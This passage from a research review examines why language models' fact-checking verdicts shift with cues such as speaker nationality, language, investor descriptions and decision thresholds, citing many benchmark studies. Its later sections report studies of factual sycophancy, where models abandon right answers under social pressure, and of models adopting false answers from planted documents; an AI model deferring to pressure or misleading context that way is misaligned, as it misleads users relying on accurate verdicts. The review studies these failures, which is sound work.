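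They measured preferences in log-odds:

$$\text{preference for China} = \ln\frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{other country})}$$

A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of China, and +3 means about 20 to 1. These are the results in English:

| Family | Developer's country | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | China | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −1.47 | −0.10 |
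| Baichuan 2 7B | China | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 8B, Mistral 7B | US, US, France | −0.73 to −0.15 | −2.77 to −0.96 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China during post-training, and all three Western models moved away from it, so six of the seven moved towards their developer's side. If each family were equally likely to move either way, at least six would do this by chance one time in 16. The two-sided p-value is 0.125, so the number of matches alone is weak evidence. A test that also uses the size of the changes gives 0.032. The large change in Qwen2.5 is convincing on its own, but only for that family.

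A model can also move away from China without favouring its developer's country. The French-made Mistral model was biased against France when prompted in English (−1.46). Its score rose to +0.45 in French, which Bladon and Bent interpret as the language bringing out a preference for the developer's country. But the language itself probably explains part of the change, because six of the seven models became more favourable to France in French, and Gemma, an American model, reached +0.57. Mistral's two scores are also hard to compare, because it put only 9% of its probability on the permitted answers in English, against 60% in French.

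Qwen2.5's preference does not depend on facts about real countries. Among invented countries, the model most favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" (+0.88) and least favoured the English-sounding "Bretherland" (−1.03). An instruction to be neutral reduced its preference for China from +3.09 to +1.37 without removing it. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple instructions did little to reduce models' preferences between national accounts of historical events.

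However, the preference was much weaker when Qwen2.5 explained its reasoning before choosing. Its score fell to +0.84, and across 60 answers it chose China only slightly more often than the other country. A large shift in probability does not necessarily lead to many biased decisions, and the job audit also showed this on a smaller scale.

#### Statements from a person in China

A model from a Chinese developer does not necessarily favour statements attributed to Chinese people. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements that the models had written on social, political and health topics. Each statement was presented without a source and with each of nine sources, including "a person" and a person from China, France or the US.

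All four models agreed less when the source was a person from China. The largest overall drop, 6.18%, came from DeepSeek Reasoner, the only Chinese model. On politics and international relations, the differences between the models were much greater:

| Model | Drop in agreement when the source was a person from China |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.43% |
| Grok 2 | 14.22% |
| Mistral | 4.51% (not statistically significant) |
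| o3-mini | 2.64% |

DeepSeek's explanations suggest that its agreement fell so far because it rated whether a statement suited the speaker, instead of whether it agreed with the statement. It gave 85% agreement to a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence when the source was "a person", but 0% when the source was a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 did the same with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare. Its agreement fell from 95% to 0% when the source was American, because the statement did not match the American system.

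A fact-checking model could make the same mistake by judging a claim false because the named speaker seemed unlikely to make it. But the statements in this experiment are mostly opinions, so the results do not show how often nationality changes a verdict on a factual claim. The models also differ in both size and developer, so the ninefold difference between DeepSeek and o3-mini cannot be attributed to training alone.

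#### Beliefs about world leaders

DeepSeek does appear more favourable to China when asked about China's leader. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the American and French models did, especially in simplified Chinese. Yet it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest among the places in the survey. Mistral, the French model, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

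These ratings are compatible with the fall in agreement that Germani and Spitale found. A model can rate Xi relatively highly and still reject a statement because it conflicts with the views the model associates with a Chinese speaker. "Home-country bias" is therefore too broad a name for either result.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether favouring a leader makes a model more likely to accept false claims about them. They told DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4o how favourably to regard each leader, then asked how much each model agreed with one flattering and one hostile claim. One flattering claim was that Vladimir Putin knelt before Xi in Moscow. Both models agreed more with the flattering claims when told to regard the leader more favourably. Their agreement with the hostile claims usually fell, but the effect was weak in GPT-4o, and DeepSeek consistently rejected the hostile claims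 about Xi and Macron.

The researchers collected 500 answers for each level of favourability, but they did so by repeating questions about only one claim of each kind per leader. They also told the models which attitudes to take instead of using the models' own. The experiment shows that an instruction to favour someone can affect judgements of misinformation, but it did not test whether DeepSeek's own, milder preference for Xi has the same effect.

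### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Leading closed models also differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they do not know. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge in fields such as business, law and health. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

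In autumn 2026 the guessing rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On an earlier version of the test, in September, it was 60% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 54% for its replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The newer test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the rate covers only questions a model did not answer correctly, so removing easy questions probably explains little of the gap. If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a guessing rate of 54% would mean about 22 wrong answers, and a rate of 4% would mean fewer than two.

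The two OpenAI models came out seven days apart, so the rate can change quickly within a family. The developers do not publish these models' sizes, so the figures cannot separate the effects of size and training.

The test measures guessing but not deviation, because it does not compare answers with and without a cue. A model that confidently gives the same wrong date whoever asks has a high guessing rate but no deviation. Deviation is also possible at a low guessing rate, because a model that declines most hard questions could still answer the rest differently depending on who is asking.

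## Does thin training coverage explain the larger deviations?

Small models might deviate more because of their training coverage, meaning how often and how well a fact, topic or language appears in the training data. When a fact, or the language of a claim, is rare in that data, a small model stores it poorly because it has fewer parameters. Its verdict then depends more on the cue, which is often the only other information in the prompt. This last step is the least certain, because a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true could instead give a fixed answer. For example, a model that answered False to every claim it did not recognise would often be wrong, but its verdict on those claims would not change with the cue.

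Liu and colleagues mention coverage only briefly. They suggest that limited exposure to low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) may explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku's FALSE-class score deviated unusually far in Bengali. They also call data coverage a likely reason why descriptions of Asian markets tended to lower scores while descriptions of the American market tended to raise them. They tested neither idea. The second differs from the explanation above because the claims stayed the same and only the investor's market changed. If coverage matters there, it is coverage of the market described, not of the facts in the claim.

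### Rare facts and small models

It is well established that language models recall facts less reliably when the subject is rare in their training data. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models' accuracy on factual questions rose with the number of training documents about the subject. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models reliably recalled facts only about popular subjects.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model stores about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) if each fact appears 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit if each appears 100 times. At these rates, an 8B model could hold about 2 gigabytes of frequently repeated facts or 1 gigabyte of rarer ones, and a 32B model could hold four times as much. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025)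 gives a higher estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, but it counts all the information a model keeps about its training data and comes from models of at most 1.5B parameters.

Any of these models could easily store the facts behind 144 claims, but training does not preserve all facts equally well. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, explains why rare facts are less likely to be retained. Common facts repeatedly change the parameters in a consistent direction, while a rare fact produces only a few erratic changes. Predicting a generic phrase can also reduce training error more than learning the correct but rare name.

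Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and rarity in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. For 16 models with known sizes, this formula fitted the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$q = \sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

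Here $P$ is the number of parameters, which must be in billions for the constants to make sense, and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a rough substitute for its frequency in the training data. Size alone explained 42.1% of the variation in quality, and the number of works explained a further 17.8%. Applying the formula to the most and least common of the topics gives these values:

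| Model size | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70B | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405B | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The gap between the 8B and 70B models is about 0.3 on the common topic but only 0.1 on the rare one, because neither model recalls much about the rare topic. So if thin coverage explains why small models deviate more, the difference between model sizes should be greatest for moderately rare facts, which the larger model has learned and the smaller one has not.

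Smith and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, one of the less stable models in the financial benchmark, recalled references very poorly. Its average quality was 0.05, and it listed an author called Smith for all 24 topics. But they also found differences of up to 0.23 between models of the same size, such as Llama 8B and Qwen3-8B, so size is only part of the explanation even for recall.

Writing a reference from memory is also harder than judging a claim that is already in the prompt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that leading models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but were much worse at recalling the rare ones. If this applies to claims about finance, some models may have stored the relevant fact but fail to recall it. A cue could then change a verdict by making the fact easier or harder to recall, even though the training data covered it.

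The Qwen3 results do not fit a simple explanation based on storage capacity either. Qwen3-14B can store more facts than Qwen3-8B, yet it deviated more in the TRUE class. Closed models cannot help settle the question because their sizes are undisclosed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates those sizes from the number of rare facts a model recalls, but this assumes that size determines knowledge, which is part of what needs testing.

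A direct test would rate each claim's rarity, for instance by how many views the Wikipedia pages on its subjects get, and check whether flip rates rise with rarity. Liu and colleagues did not do this, and their main set is badly suited to it because they chose claims of worldwide interest, many about famous brands. They set aside 358 other financial claims as regional. Some of these are probably rarer, but the label is a poor measure of rarity, since the annotators' guidelines list the US Democratic Party as an example of a regional subject.

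### The same claims in four languages

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate the 144 claims into Chinese, Greek and Bengali, and native speakers corrected the poor translations. The facts are the same in every language, so this comparison tests how well a model handles the language, not whether the training data contained the fact. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the models without a cue.

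| Model | English | Chinese | Greek | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.9 | 80.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.5 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.2 | 72.9 | 81.3 | 30.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.5 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 72.2 |
| Mistral-NEMO | 84.7 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.3 | 79.2 |

Llama 3.3 70B is more than twice the size of Qwen3-32B, but its accuracy was 58 points lower in Bengali than in English, while Qwen3-32B's was 3 points higher. Training coverage of a language can evidently differ between developers regardless of model size. GPT-4.1 was almost as accurate in Bengali as in English, though it may have had an advantage because it produced most of the translations.

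A model that always answered False would again have 84.0% accuracy. The published scores suggest that Qwen3-32B correctly identified 11 of the 23 true claims in both English and Bengali, and that GPT-4.1 identified 16 in both. Mistral-NEMO's accuracy was also the same in both languages, but its Bengali scores are consistent with answering True to only one claim.

Unusable answers may account for part of Llama's fall. There are at least two explanations for its Bengali accuracy and macro-F1. Llama may have given a verdict on every claim and accepted 94 of the 121 false ones, which would be a serious failure of judgement. Or it may have given about 82 unusable answers and judged most of the other claims correctly, which would be largely a failure to follow the expected format.

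The same problem affects Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only model that Liu and colleagues suggested had limited exposure to Bengali. It got 104 of the 144 Bengali claims right. Its macro-F1 would have been at least 0.42 if all its answers had been True or False, but the benchmark lists it as 0.341, so some answers were probably unusable. These may have contributed to its large deviation.

#### Deviation in Chinese and English

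Accuracy in a language does not measure how strongly a cue changes the verdicts. The Chinese results are more useful for that than the Bengali ones, because Llama 3.3 70B's Chinese scores are consistent with it having given a usable answer to every claim. Liu and colleagues wrote 15 descriptions that imply an investor's or owner's habit of mind without naming it. These changed Llama's FALSE-class F1 by an average of about 0.01 in English and about 0.10 in Chinese. The score of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from a Chinese developer, changed by only 0.013 in English and 0.006 in Chinese.

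This is some of the best evidence for an effect of coverage, because the same model reacted about ten times as strongly to the same descriptions in a different language. It supports language coverage as the explanation more than model size, since the larger model was less stable. However, all 15 descriptions raised Llama's score by similar amounts, 0.07 to 0.12. Without a description, Llama had accepted about 35 of the false claims in Chinese. The extra instruction that came with every description may have made it more likely to reject claims, whatever investor habits were described. Qwen3-8B's small changes are also weak evidence of stability, since it answered False to most claims anyway.

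Across all 22 models, Liu and colleagues found that deviations for the FALSE class were largest in Bengali, as thin training coverage would predict. For the TRUE class, deviations were largest in Chinese, while those in English, Greek and Bengali were similar to one another. Chinese has far more text available for training than Greek or Bengali, so the amount of text cannot explain the TRUE result.

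Older models had larger gaps in accuracy between languages. In *Poly-FEVER* (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 judged 74.3% of a set of climate claims correctly in English but 41.2% in Bengali. The results for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B suggest that newer models can largely close this gap.

### Does evidence make verdicts steadier?

If small models deviate because they lack the relevant facts, supplying those facts should reduce the deviation, and reduce it most in the small models. Let $FR$ be the flip rate for a given cue. The effect of evidence on the gap between a small and a large model is then

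$$\left(FR_{\text{small}} - FR_{\text{large}}\right)_{\text{no evidence}} - \left(FR_{\text{small}} - FR_{\text{large}}\right)_{\text{evidence}}$$

A positive value would mean that evidence narrows the gap. The largest relevant study measured accuracy, not flip rates, so this value can't be calculated from its results, but they show how well models of different sizes use evidence.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings on its six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on fire". In one condition, the models received only the claim and the name of whoever made it. In another, they also received the six most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles. The table gives macro-F1 for 6,137 claims. Guessing at random would score about 0.16.

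| Model | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1, reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Reasoning before answering helped only a little. Three of the four reasoning models scored higher than their standard counterparts, by 0.06 on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower. Web search helped GPT-4o much more, but it lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score slightly, from 0.32 to 0.27. The summaries helped every model, but they were unusually strong evidence. Each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and in 98% of cases the six summaries included the one for the claim being tested, so a model could get the right answer by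 copying the verdict.

Even so, Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.38. The gap between it and the 90B model grew from 0.06 without summaries to 0.46 with them. The 3B model often failed to use an answer that was already in the prompt, so lack of knowledge was not its only problem. In a test of deviation, adding evidence might likewise make the large models deviate less but do little for the smallest.

The 3B model's behaviour without summaries is also relevant to the third step of the explanation. Judging from its scores, it rated about 70% of claims "Mostly false". It seems to have given this rating by default, which by itself would produce little deviation. DeVerna and colleagues never changed the name that came with a claim, so their results do not show whether the name affected the other 30% of ratings.

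#### Evidence from biased searches

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied how bias passes through a fact-checking system that looks up evidence. Llama 3.1 8B first writes an imaginary fact-check of the claim. The system uses that text to search for real documents, and the model then gives a verdict based on what the search finds. The researchers told the model to write the imaginary fact-check in support of the claim, against it, or from a balanced point of view, and ran the whole process on 500 claims for each instruction.

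The three versions led to different evidence. Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap between two sets of documents by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.42 for the supporting and refuting versions, which means that 59% of the documents in one set were also in the other if the sets were equally large. It was 0.56, or 72% of the documents, for the refuting and balanced versions. Yet the verdicts hardly changed overall. The supporting version moved 4 percentage points from "Refuted" to "Supported", and the other two changed no category by more than 0.8 points.

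This stability is encouraging, but the study is not an adequate test of the coverage explanation. It does not report a flip rate, so opposite changes may have cancelled out. It used only one model size, and the bias entered through the search rather than through a cue in the final prompt. Bakke and Heggelund also asked the model to judge the claims from memory alone. It answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 47% of them, compared with 2.4% in the full system. Missing knowledge may lead a model to abstain when it has this option, but the financial benchmark offered only True and False.

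### Remembered fact-checks

Larger models may be steadier because they have memorised the published verdicts. All 144 claims in the main financial set come from Snopes, which had posted its verdicts online, many of them years before the test. A model that had memorised these verdicts could ignore a description of an investor without being any better at judging claims, and its stability would disappear on claims it had not seen.

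Exact recall of verdicts seems limited. GPT-4.1 missed 7 of the 23 true claims even without a cue. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-4o without search gave PolitiFact's rating for only 27% of claims, and o1 for 42%, although PolitiFact had published a rating for every one. A model might still retain the gist of an article's conclusion, which would often be enough to choose between True and False.

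Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested how much verdicts depend on memory by replacing people, places, dates and other named items in claims with placeholders. For example, "Kanye West is running for President" became a statement about an unnamed person. Three models judged 2,554 claims in both forms without being given any evidence. Most of the claims date from 2020 or earlier. Two of the models were trained on text from that period, while the third, GPT-2-XL, had training data that ended in 2017.

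| Model | True claims accepted, names shown | True claims accepted, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 27.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-2-XL | 39.4% | 68.6% |

Once the names were removed, Qwen3-14B mostly answered False. Its overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points because it rejected more of the false claims as well as more of the true ones. Its probability of True fell by an average of 0.28 for true claims but only 0.09 for false ones, so a general shift towards False cannot fully explain the change. GPT-2-XL's probabilities changed by almost the same amount for both kinds of claim.

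Lu and Setiawan conclude that Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 mostly recognised the true claims from memory. That seems right, but the models need not have remembered a fact-check. A model could know from ordinary news reports that Kanye West ran for president in 2020, and a fact-checker should know such things. Hiding the name keeps the model from using either kind of memory, so it can't show which kind the model relied on. GPT-2-XL is also a weak comparison because it was less accurate than a model that always answered False, so it had little knowledge that hiding the name could block.

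### Claims from after the training cutoff

Testing models on newer claims can separate the two kinds of memory from judgement. If Snopes or PolitiFact checked a claim after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, that data cannot include the verdict. Researchers have compared accuracy before and after the cutoff several times, with conflicting results. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.1% on claims from before 2024 to 48.7% on the newest ones. Saju and colleagues found that it rose from 72.6% to 80.5% after the cutoff, though GPT-4o's many refusals may account for part of that rise.

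A model's training data may already contain enough information to judge a recent claim. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had published in the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared its evidence with that in the published article. By this measure, the models could answer between 17% and 29% of the claims from their training data. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could reject it by combining his year of birth with the minimum age for senators.

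Even with web search, all six models were 5 to 11 percentage points less accurate on the remaining claims than on these familiar ones, although the drop was not statistically significant for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest macro-F1 on the familiar claims, but GPT-5.2 had the highest on the others. He et al. identified familiar claims by comparing texts automatically, and two of their three measures agreed with human judges only 76% and 82% of the time, so the exact shares of familiar claims are uncertain.

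A claim's date may matter less when the model is given evidence. *CAAFC* (2026) tested a fact-checking system based on Llama 3.3 70B on 196 claims that appeared after the model's release. With the evidence the system retrieved, the model was right 90.8% of the time, nearly the same as on older claims.

However, the evidence can reveal the answer. Lu and Setiawan found that Qwen3-14B was 75.3% accurate without evidence, 78.2% with documents from before the claim, and 84.4% with documents from any date. Part of the last gain came from claims for which they could find no earlier documents. For claims that had earlier documents, adding later ones raised accuracy by 3.1 points.

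All these studies measured accuracy, so none shows whether a cue changes verdicts more on new claims than on old ones. To test this, researchers would need to give small and large models the same cues with claims from before and after their cutoffs, with and without evidence. The evidence would have to be older than the claim and contain no fact-checker's verdict. If large models are steadier because they remember verdicts, their advantage should shrink on new claims. If small models deviate because they lack background facts, the advantage should shrink when the evidence supplies those facts, provided the small models can use it. Lu and Setiawan note that no collection yet pairs claims from after the cutoff with dated evidence, so researchers would first have to build one.

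## Do verdicts close to the decision threshold explain them?

The benchmark paper's other explanation concerns how a model turns what it knows into a verdict. Liu and colleagues wrote that models have "conservative and tightly clustered decision boundaries" (that is, decision thresholds) when they identify false claims. They do not define "tightly clustered", but they use the phrase to interpret the finding that most models' deviations in the FALSE class stayed close to zero whichever investor the prompt described.

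They inferred the boundaries from F1 scores instead of measuring the probabilities of True and False. F1 cannot show where a threshold lies or how far a claim is from it, so until someone tests the explanation, the phrase only restates the finding. It is also easy to misread. Verdicts are stable when the threshold barely moves, but a verdict on a claim close to the threshold is unstable because a slight change can reverse it. Small models might deviate more because more of the claims they judge are close to the threshold.

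### A threshold model

Suppose that a language model gives each claim a score, negative for false and positive for true, and answers True when the score is above zero. A claim's margin is the distance of its score from zero. A cue adds the same amount, called the push, to every score. If the scores of true claims follow a normal distribution with average $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, and the push is $k$, then

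$$\text{share of true claims judged true} = \Phi(\mu + k)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The table shows a push of −0.5 in two models.

| Average score of true claims | Judged true without the cue | Judged true with the cue | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 50.0% | −19.1 |
| 2.0 | 97.7% | 93.3% | −4.4 |

The shift is the same size in both models, but it changes more than four times as many verdicts in the model with smaller margins. That model would seem more biased about investors if we looked only at flip rates, but the difference arises only because it is less confident about the claims.

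A small model could therefore deviate more for three reasons. The cue could shift its scores further. Its margins could be smaller because it is less certain about the facts. Its threshold could also favour False too much, which has the same effect as subtracting a constant from every score. Training the model to ignore the cue would reduce the shift, and better knowledge would widen the margins, but anyone with access to the probabilities can move the threshold without retraining the model.

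### Why leaning towards False makes the TRUE class fragile

Two hypothetical models distinguish true from false claims equally well. In the first, true claims score +1 on average and false claims −1, so the threshold lies midway between them. In the second, every score is one unit lower. The table shows the effect of a push of −0.5 on both models, with 23 true and 121 false claims, as in the financial benchmark.

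| Threshold | True claims judged true | False claims judged true | Change in F1, TRUE | Change in F1, FALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 84.1% → 69.1% | 15.9% → 6.7% | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Towards False | 50.0% → 30.9% | 2.3% → 0.6% | −0.16 | −0.01 |

When a model leans towards False, true claims are near the decision threshold and false claims are far from it. The second model's results resemble the benchmark's, with a large change in the TRUE class and almost none in the FALSE class. The lean towards False can therefore explain both the stable scores for false claims and the unstable scores for true ones. In the first model, the same push towards False raises the scores for both classes, because the gain from rejecting more false claims outweighs the loss from rejecting some true ones.

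The speaker-gender study supports this account without relying on F1 or on a set with few true claims. Five of its six models were more sensitive to the title on true statements than on false ones. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that gender matters more when a statement has no obvious sign of being false, or in other words, when its margin is small.

Their flip rates also show that at least one model leaned towards False. When a male title replaced the neutral one, 33.9% of Llama-3.2 3B's True verdicts became False. About 23.1% of all its verdicts changed, roughly half in each direction, so it must have judged only about a third of the statements true with the neutral title, while fact-checkers had rated 58% of them true. Its True verdicts were about twice as likely to change as its False ones.

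#### Is it wrong to lean towards False?

A model may have good reason to expect that a claim sent for checking is false. Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, gathered 137,393 claims that fact-checkers around the world had clearly rated true or false, and 91% of them were false. Bayes' rule combines such a base rate with the evidence about a particular claim:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{claim})} = \text{evidence} + \ln\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

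The last term is the same for every claim, so it acts like a shift in the decision threshold. It is −2.3 for the claims that Qazi and colleagues gathered and −1.7 for the financial set. Leaning towards False can therefore improve accuracy on such claims, although it makes verdicts on the true ones easier to overturn. Models may have learned this base rate from published fact-checks, but post-training that discourages them from endorsing doubtful claims could have the same effect. A prompt could also have this effect, such as the one in the speaker-gender study, which told the model it was a fake news detection expert.

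### Applying the model to the financial benchmark

According to the baseline counts inferred earlier, GPT-4.1 accepted 16 true and 8 false claims, and Qwen3-8B accepted 3 true and 5 false claims. These counts give a rough position for both models on this scale, assuming that scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Model | Average score, true claims | Average score, false claims | Verdicts changed by a push of −0.5 | Change in F1, TRUE |
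|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.51 | −1.50 | about 10 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.12 | −1.74 | about 5 | −0.10 |

Verdicts close to the decision threshold do not explain the difference between Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1. Most true claims fall well on the False side of Qwen3-8B's threshold, so the push changes only half as many verdicts for Qwen3-8B as for GPT-4.1. Qwen3-8B's F1 still changes more, because it gives so few True verdicts that each one affects the score more.

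The actual deviations, averaged over 30 descriptions, were 0.15 for Qwen3-8B and 0.04 for GPT-4.1. If lowered scores produced these deviations, the reduction would have to be about 0.9 in Qwen3-8B and 0.4 in GPT-4.1. A larger reduction in Qwen3-8B could account for the part of the gap that F1 does not create, though GPT-4.1's deviation may be due to chance.

A uniform push also cannot explain Qwen3-8B's jump to 0.524 with the loss-averse retail investor description, because with the discernment estimated above, no uniform push would raise the score beyond about 0.34. Unless that estimate is very inaccurate, the description must have raised the scores of true claims more than those of false ones. The estimate could be that inaccurate because it depends on only eight True verdicts.

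The threshold model better explains why Llama 3.3 70B reacted much more strongly in Chinese than in English. Llama accepted about 35 of the false claims in Chinese at baseline, so many of them probably lay near its threshold. A push of −0.5 would raise its FALSE-class F1 in Chinese by about 0.08, close to the actual rises of 0.07 to 0.12. If Llama's 17 baseline errors in English were divided evenly between the two classes, the same push would change the English score by about 0.01, which also matches the actual change. The difference between the baselines is enough to explain the stronger reactions in Chinese, even if the cue was no more powerful in that language.

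### Do cues really push scores in this way?

The best direct test comes from models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added random Wikipedia passages to questions such as whether a picture contains a certain object. They measured each answer's margin as

$$m = \ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$$

A straight line described the effect well. If $m_0$ is the margin without the passage and $m_c$ the margin with it, then

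$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one set of questions, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05, so the passage nearly halved every margin and then shifted it towards "no". The new margin is positive only if the old one was above $-b/a$, or 1.91. The formula therefore predicts that a "yes" will become a "no" unless it had at least 87% of the probability shared by the two answers. The line accounted for 74% to 90% of the variation in the two models for which Wang and colleagues list the fit. In all the models tested, flips were most common among answers with small margins.

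A cue can shrink margins as well as shift them, which the simple threshold model leaves out. Wang and colleagues suggest that the added text takes a share of the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs the parts of a prompt against one another. If the original question keeps a share $\lambda$ of the attention, its contribution to the margin is multiplied by $\lambda$, and the irrelevant text adds a constant.

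The effect of model size depended on how the prompt introduced the passage. On one test, when the passage followed the question without an introduction, it changed 20.5% of the answers from the 2B version of Qwen2-VL and 4.3% of those from the 7B version. When the prompt included a line describing the passage as possibly related to the image, the figures were 33.4% and 42.0%. The same reversal occurred on all four tests. The larger model may simply have followed the hint more faithfully. The investor prompts in the financial benchmark also included an instruction to take the scenario into account, so they could have had a similar effect.

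Instructions and layout can shift scores a lot even without a misleading hint. Liu and Chu (2026) found in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* that the template around a question typically affected the values behind a model's answer more than the question itself did. This is another reason to give the baseline prompt the same instructions as the prompt with the cue.

Small margins also predict flips when the edit gives no hint. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made minor changes to the wording of French questions and sorted six models' originally correct answers into four groups by margin. In every model, the group with the smallest margins had the highest flip rate, for both light and heavy edits.

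### Do larger models have larger margins?

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separated margins from pushes in 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. The models chose between a right and a wrong answer to a factual question, with or without social pressure towards the wrong one. The researchers measured the truth margin as

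$$S = \ln P(\text{right}) - \ln P(\text{wrong})$$

A model gives in when the pressure reduces $S$ by more than its starting value, $S_0$. With $\Delta S$ for the change under pressure, the difference between a small and a large model afterwards has two parts:

$$S^{\text{large}} - S^{\text{small}} = \left(S_0^{\text{large}} - S_0^{\text{small}}\right) + \left(\Delta S^{\text{large}} - \Delta S^{\text{small}}\right)$$

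The first bracket compares their margins and the second compares how far the pressure moved them.

Margins grew with size in both base and post-trained models. Under pressure, larger base models moved slightly further than smaller ones, whereas larger post-trained models moved less. Post-training could make small models easier to sway, but it usually made large ones more robust, mainly by widening their margins. This is good evidence that margins contribute to larger models' advantage, at least when someone endorses a false answer.

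Changes in margin are harder to compare between models, because a model with more extreme probabilities tends to move further on this scale under the same pressure. De Marez and colleagues therefore also divided each change by the spread of that model's baseline margins.

Investor descriptions endorse no answer, so they are more like the study's control prompts, in which the user claimed only to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor. These prompts changed fewer than 1% of answers, while an expert's argument for the wrong answer changed 55%. But the study used only questions for which the model already preferred the right answer and could produce it at least once in 20 attempts without seeing the options. For the typical question, it did so 19 times. Margins were probably large on such questions, so a weak influence would rarely change a verdict. Verdicts on claims the model barely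 knows might change more often, but this experiment excluded most of those claims.

### Does firm knowledge resist context?

Models keep an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, then gave them documents containing altered answers. Models adopted the document's answer more often when they had assigned a lower probability to their original answer. They also rejected the document more often when the altered answer was far from their own, such as a dose ten times too high.

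Margins alone are not a full explanation, because some models accepted wrong answers from documents much more readily than others. GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of cases where its own answer was right, while Claude Opus did so in 31.3%. Claude Opus followed the documents less often than GPT-4o even when the alterations were the same size. Both were among the strongest models of early 2024, so capability is unlikely to explain the difference.

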